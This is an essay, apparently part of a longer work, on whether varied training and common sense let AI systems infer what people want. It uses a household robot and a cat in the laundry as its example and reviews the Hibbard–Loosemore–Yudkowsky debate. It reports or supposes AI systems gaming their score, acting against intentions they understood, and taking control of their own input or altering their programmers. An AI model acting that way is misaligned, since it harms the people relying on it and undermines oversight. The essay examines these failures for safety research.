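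A robot that expects people to make planning mistakes can learn what they want from their failures. Suppose its owner walks up to the fridge with both hands full of food and can't open it. A perfect planner would have put something down first, so a robot that expects perfect planning must conclude that she didn't want the fridge open. Suppose instead the robot thinks that people who want to put food away forget they'll need a free hand for the door 30 percent of the time, and that someone with another goal would behave like this 10 percent of the time. If 95 percent of people carrying food to a fridge want to put it away, the odds that she does are (0.95 × 0.3) to (0.05 × 0.1), or 57 to 1, and the robot can open the door for her.

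*Building machines that better understand human goals* (Gordon, 2020) reports that the program identified the right goal 75 percent of the time and ran 20 to 150 times as fast as an earlier method. However, the problems were small and the possible goals were fixed in advance. Later versions relax some of these limits. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) works from descriptions in ordinary language but still assumes that people's mistakes aren't systematic. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) lets the program propose goals as it watches. When someone spelling a word with blocks puts *i* on top of *n*, it proposes "pink" and checks whether the next moves fit. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any such program needs assumptions about how people plan. Researchers wrote those assumptions into this program, so none of its competence comes from task diversity.

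The boat-racing agent had neither varied tasks nor background knowledge. It was trained on one game with one score, and it could not have learned from either that people enter races to finish them.

### A cat in the laundry basket

Suppose the owner asks the household robot to wash what is in the laundry basket. The robot earns a point when the basket is empty and the machine is running. A cat is asleep among the towels, and the robot has never encountered a cat.

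To handle this well, the robot has to notice that one of the soft things in the basket isn't laundry. It has to know that the machine would kill a cat and that the owner would much rather have dirty towels than a dead pet. It then has to use this knowledge to interrupt a routine that has earned a point every time so far. A simple rule wouldn't be enough. For example, Davis and Marcus, who also imagined a cleaning robot meeting a cat, pointed out that it shouldn't run the cat over, sweep it up, or put it away on a shelf. A rule against damaging things would forbid the first two but not necessarily the third.

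Varied training would have helped if it had included animals in many places and a grader that deducted points for harming them. Training in ten thousand homes without animals would have made matters worse by teaching the robot to pick up soft things of every size and colour. An agent like those in XLand could follow the instruction "put everything except the cat in the machine", but the owner would have to notice the cat before giving it. A robot that had perfectly learned a norm about arm speed, like the one Glazer and colleagues used, would move its arm at the correct speed but still put the cat in the machine.

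A language model trained on text about cats and washing machines would almost certainly output a warning if someone described a cat inside the machine. But if the robot uses the model only to look up the right temperature for towels, it will get the temperature and no warning. The designer has to connect the model to the camera and have it check each load, or train the robot to run this check whenever something looks odd.

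The inverse-planning program could learn from the owner if she had earlier brought the basket to the machine, looked inside the machine and walked away. If its only possible goals were "wash now" and "wash later", it would choose "wash later". This would be correct but would not include her reason for waiting, so an hour later the robot might load the machine with the cat still asleep in it. To avoid this, the program would need "keep the cat safe" among its possible goals and the effect of a hot wash on cats in its description of the world.

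Task diversity may be most useful to an agent that already has common sense. Designers could train the robot on laundry that contains a different surprise each time, such as a passport, a hearing aid or a hamster, and have a grader deduct points for damage. If the robot already knew what water does to these things, it could learn the single habit of checking the load for anything its owner wouldn't want washed. Without that knowledge, it would have to learn about each new object separately. This may also help explain why OpenAI's training on health conversations improved a model's conduct in other fields, since the model already had broad knowledge of those fields.

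### Does common sense come from varied experience?

Brachman and Levesque report general agreement that people learn most of their common sense from experience, but they leave open how much of the ability to use it must be built in. Gordon describes an experiment by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which an 18-month-old watched a man carrying a stack of books bump into the closed doors of a cabinet, then walked over and opened them. A child that young has probably seen few adults struggle with furniture. She may have generalised from other failures, or she may have been born expecting people to have goals. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

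The case for experience is clearer in language models, which start with random weights and acquire their knowledge by predicting large amounts of varied text. Rare cases seem to be less of an obstacle than Davis and Marcus feared. A current model can infer from text about insects, wine and guests that a robot waiter shouldn't serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach in it, which they doubted many texts would mention. Judging by the title of a later essay, *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, they haven't changed their minds about the general problem.

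Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure how much a model already contains. They define the complexity *C*(*T*) of a task *T* as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program may also use a model's weights θ, it can usually be much shorter, and the information that the model contains about the task is the difference,

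*I*(*T*; θ) = *C*(*T*) − *C*(*T* | θ).

Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested models on mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some of these tasks, they found that as little as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, could adapt a model to perform strongly. Models that had only learned to predict text typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach the best scores. Further training shortened the necessary programs by several orders of magnitude. So the models already had most of the required information before the further training, but much of it was hard to use.

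They didn't test common sense. Researchers still disagree about how much later training adds. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making a model's existing behaviour more likely from extending what the model can do, and points out that imitation and reinforcement learning can each do either.

If common sense does come from varied experience, then diversity is a cause of common sense, but the experience need not consist of graded tasks. Adding a thousand tasks to a language model's training probably teaches it little about people compared with the text it was already trained on. The tasks can still change which parts of that knowledge guide its actions. From that text, the model has learned a lot about what users want and also about what examiners, managers and judges reward. A small amount of training may be enough to direct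 it towards either, so the breadth of its knowledge doesn't show which one it will pursue.

### Would a clever enough machine know better?

The claim that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would know what we meant goes back at least to 2006, when the AI researcher Bill Hibbard made it in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that learns to make people happy from pictures of smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard objected that such a machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

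Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, developed the objection into an argument about self-doubt. He argued that an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its information may be wrong and that it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short. If it decided to put everyone on a drip of pleasure drugs and everyone protested, the protests would be excellent evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. A machine that ignored such evidence would make so many other mistakes that it could hardly become dangerous. Loosemore thought the frightening scenarios assumed a logic-based machine that has explicit goals and never questions its conclusions. He expected a more brain-like machine, which weighs many loose constraints at once, to take much more account of context.

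Yudkowsky replied, in a passage Loosemore quotes, that a machine doesn't stand outside its own program and reinterpret it kindly. Designers could add an instruction to do what they mean, but they could get that wrong too. A machine built to make its programmers as satisfied as possible with its code might do so by altering their brains. Loosemore found this absurd, because a machine that has to check with its programmers should do so before touching their brains. He seems to have had in mind an instruction to ask before acting, which forbids altering the programmers first, while Yudkowsky had in mind an instruction to make sure they approve, which doesn't. A commenter on an online copy of Loosemore's paper added that the scenarios were only illustrations. Designers may be able to prevent each one, but they can't expect to think of every failure in advance.

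The argument from self-doubt works for mistakes about facts, such as taking the cat for a towel, but it works for goals only if the machine already aims at what people want. If a machine aims at smiling faces, a protest gives it no evidence that its plan will fail to produce smiles. Today's language models are closer to Loosemore's brain-like machines than to his logical ones, and they take account of context remarkably well. But some have acted against people's intentions after describing them correctly, so this kind of design doesn't guarantee the result he expected.

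Rohin Shah, who led the work on goal misgeneralisation with apples and shields, also expected ordinary research to give machines common sense. He thought the harder problem was how to use it so that a system acts on a correct interpretation of its instructions, though he allowed that this might be as simple as giving the instructions in plain language. He was less worried than many that such a system would take an instruction to extremes, because understanding what people mean includes understanding that they don't want that.

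Shah was commenting on a proposal to train one model on both text and camera images, so that it represents a sentence and the situation it describes in the same way. Designers could then set a goal such as "human values are satisfied", and the system would choose actions that make the world fit the sentence. One objection was that the system might find it easier to take control of the text it receives. The proposal's author also objected that a concept can work well in conversation and still fail as a target. For example, a program that recognises dogs by the texture of their fur can do well at that task but pick a rug when asked to find the best possible dog. Likewise, a robot might use the word "happy" correctly in every ordinary conversation while its idea of happiness fits a drugged owner better than a contented one, and nobody would notice until the robot began looking for the situation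 that fitted best.

A system that follows instructions might not need such a precise idea of happiness. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that designers can tolerate more errors in a system's motives if they don't ask it to pursue large, long-term goals of its own. It matters most that such a system wants to follow instructions safely. So the household robot needn't care about the cat as its owner does. It could stop, report that there is an animal in the basket and ask what to do. But it would still need enough common sense to know that the cat was worth asking about, or it would have to ask about every item in the basket.
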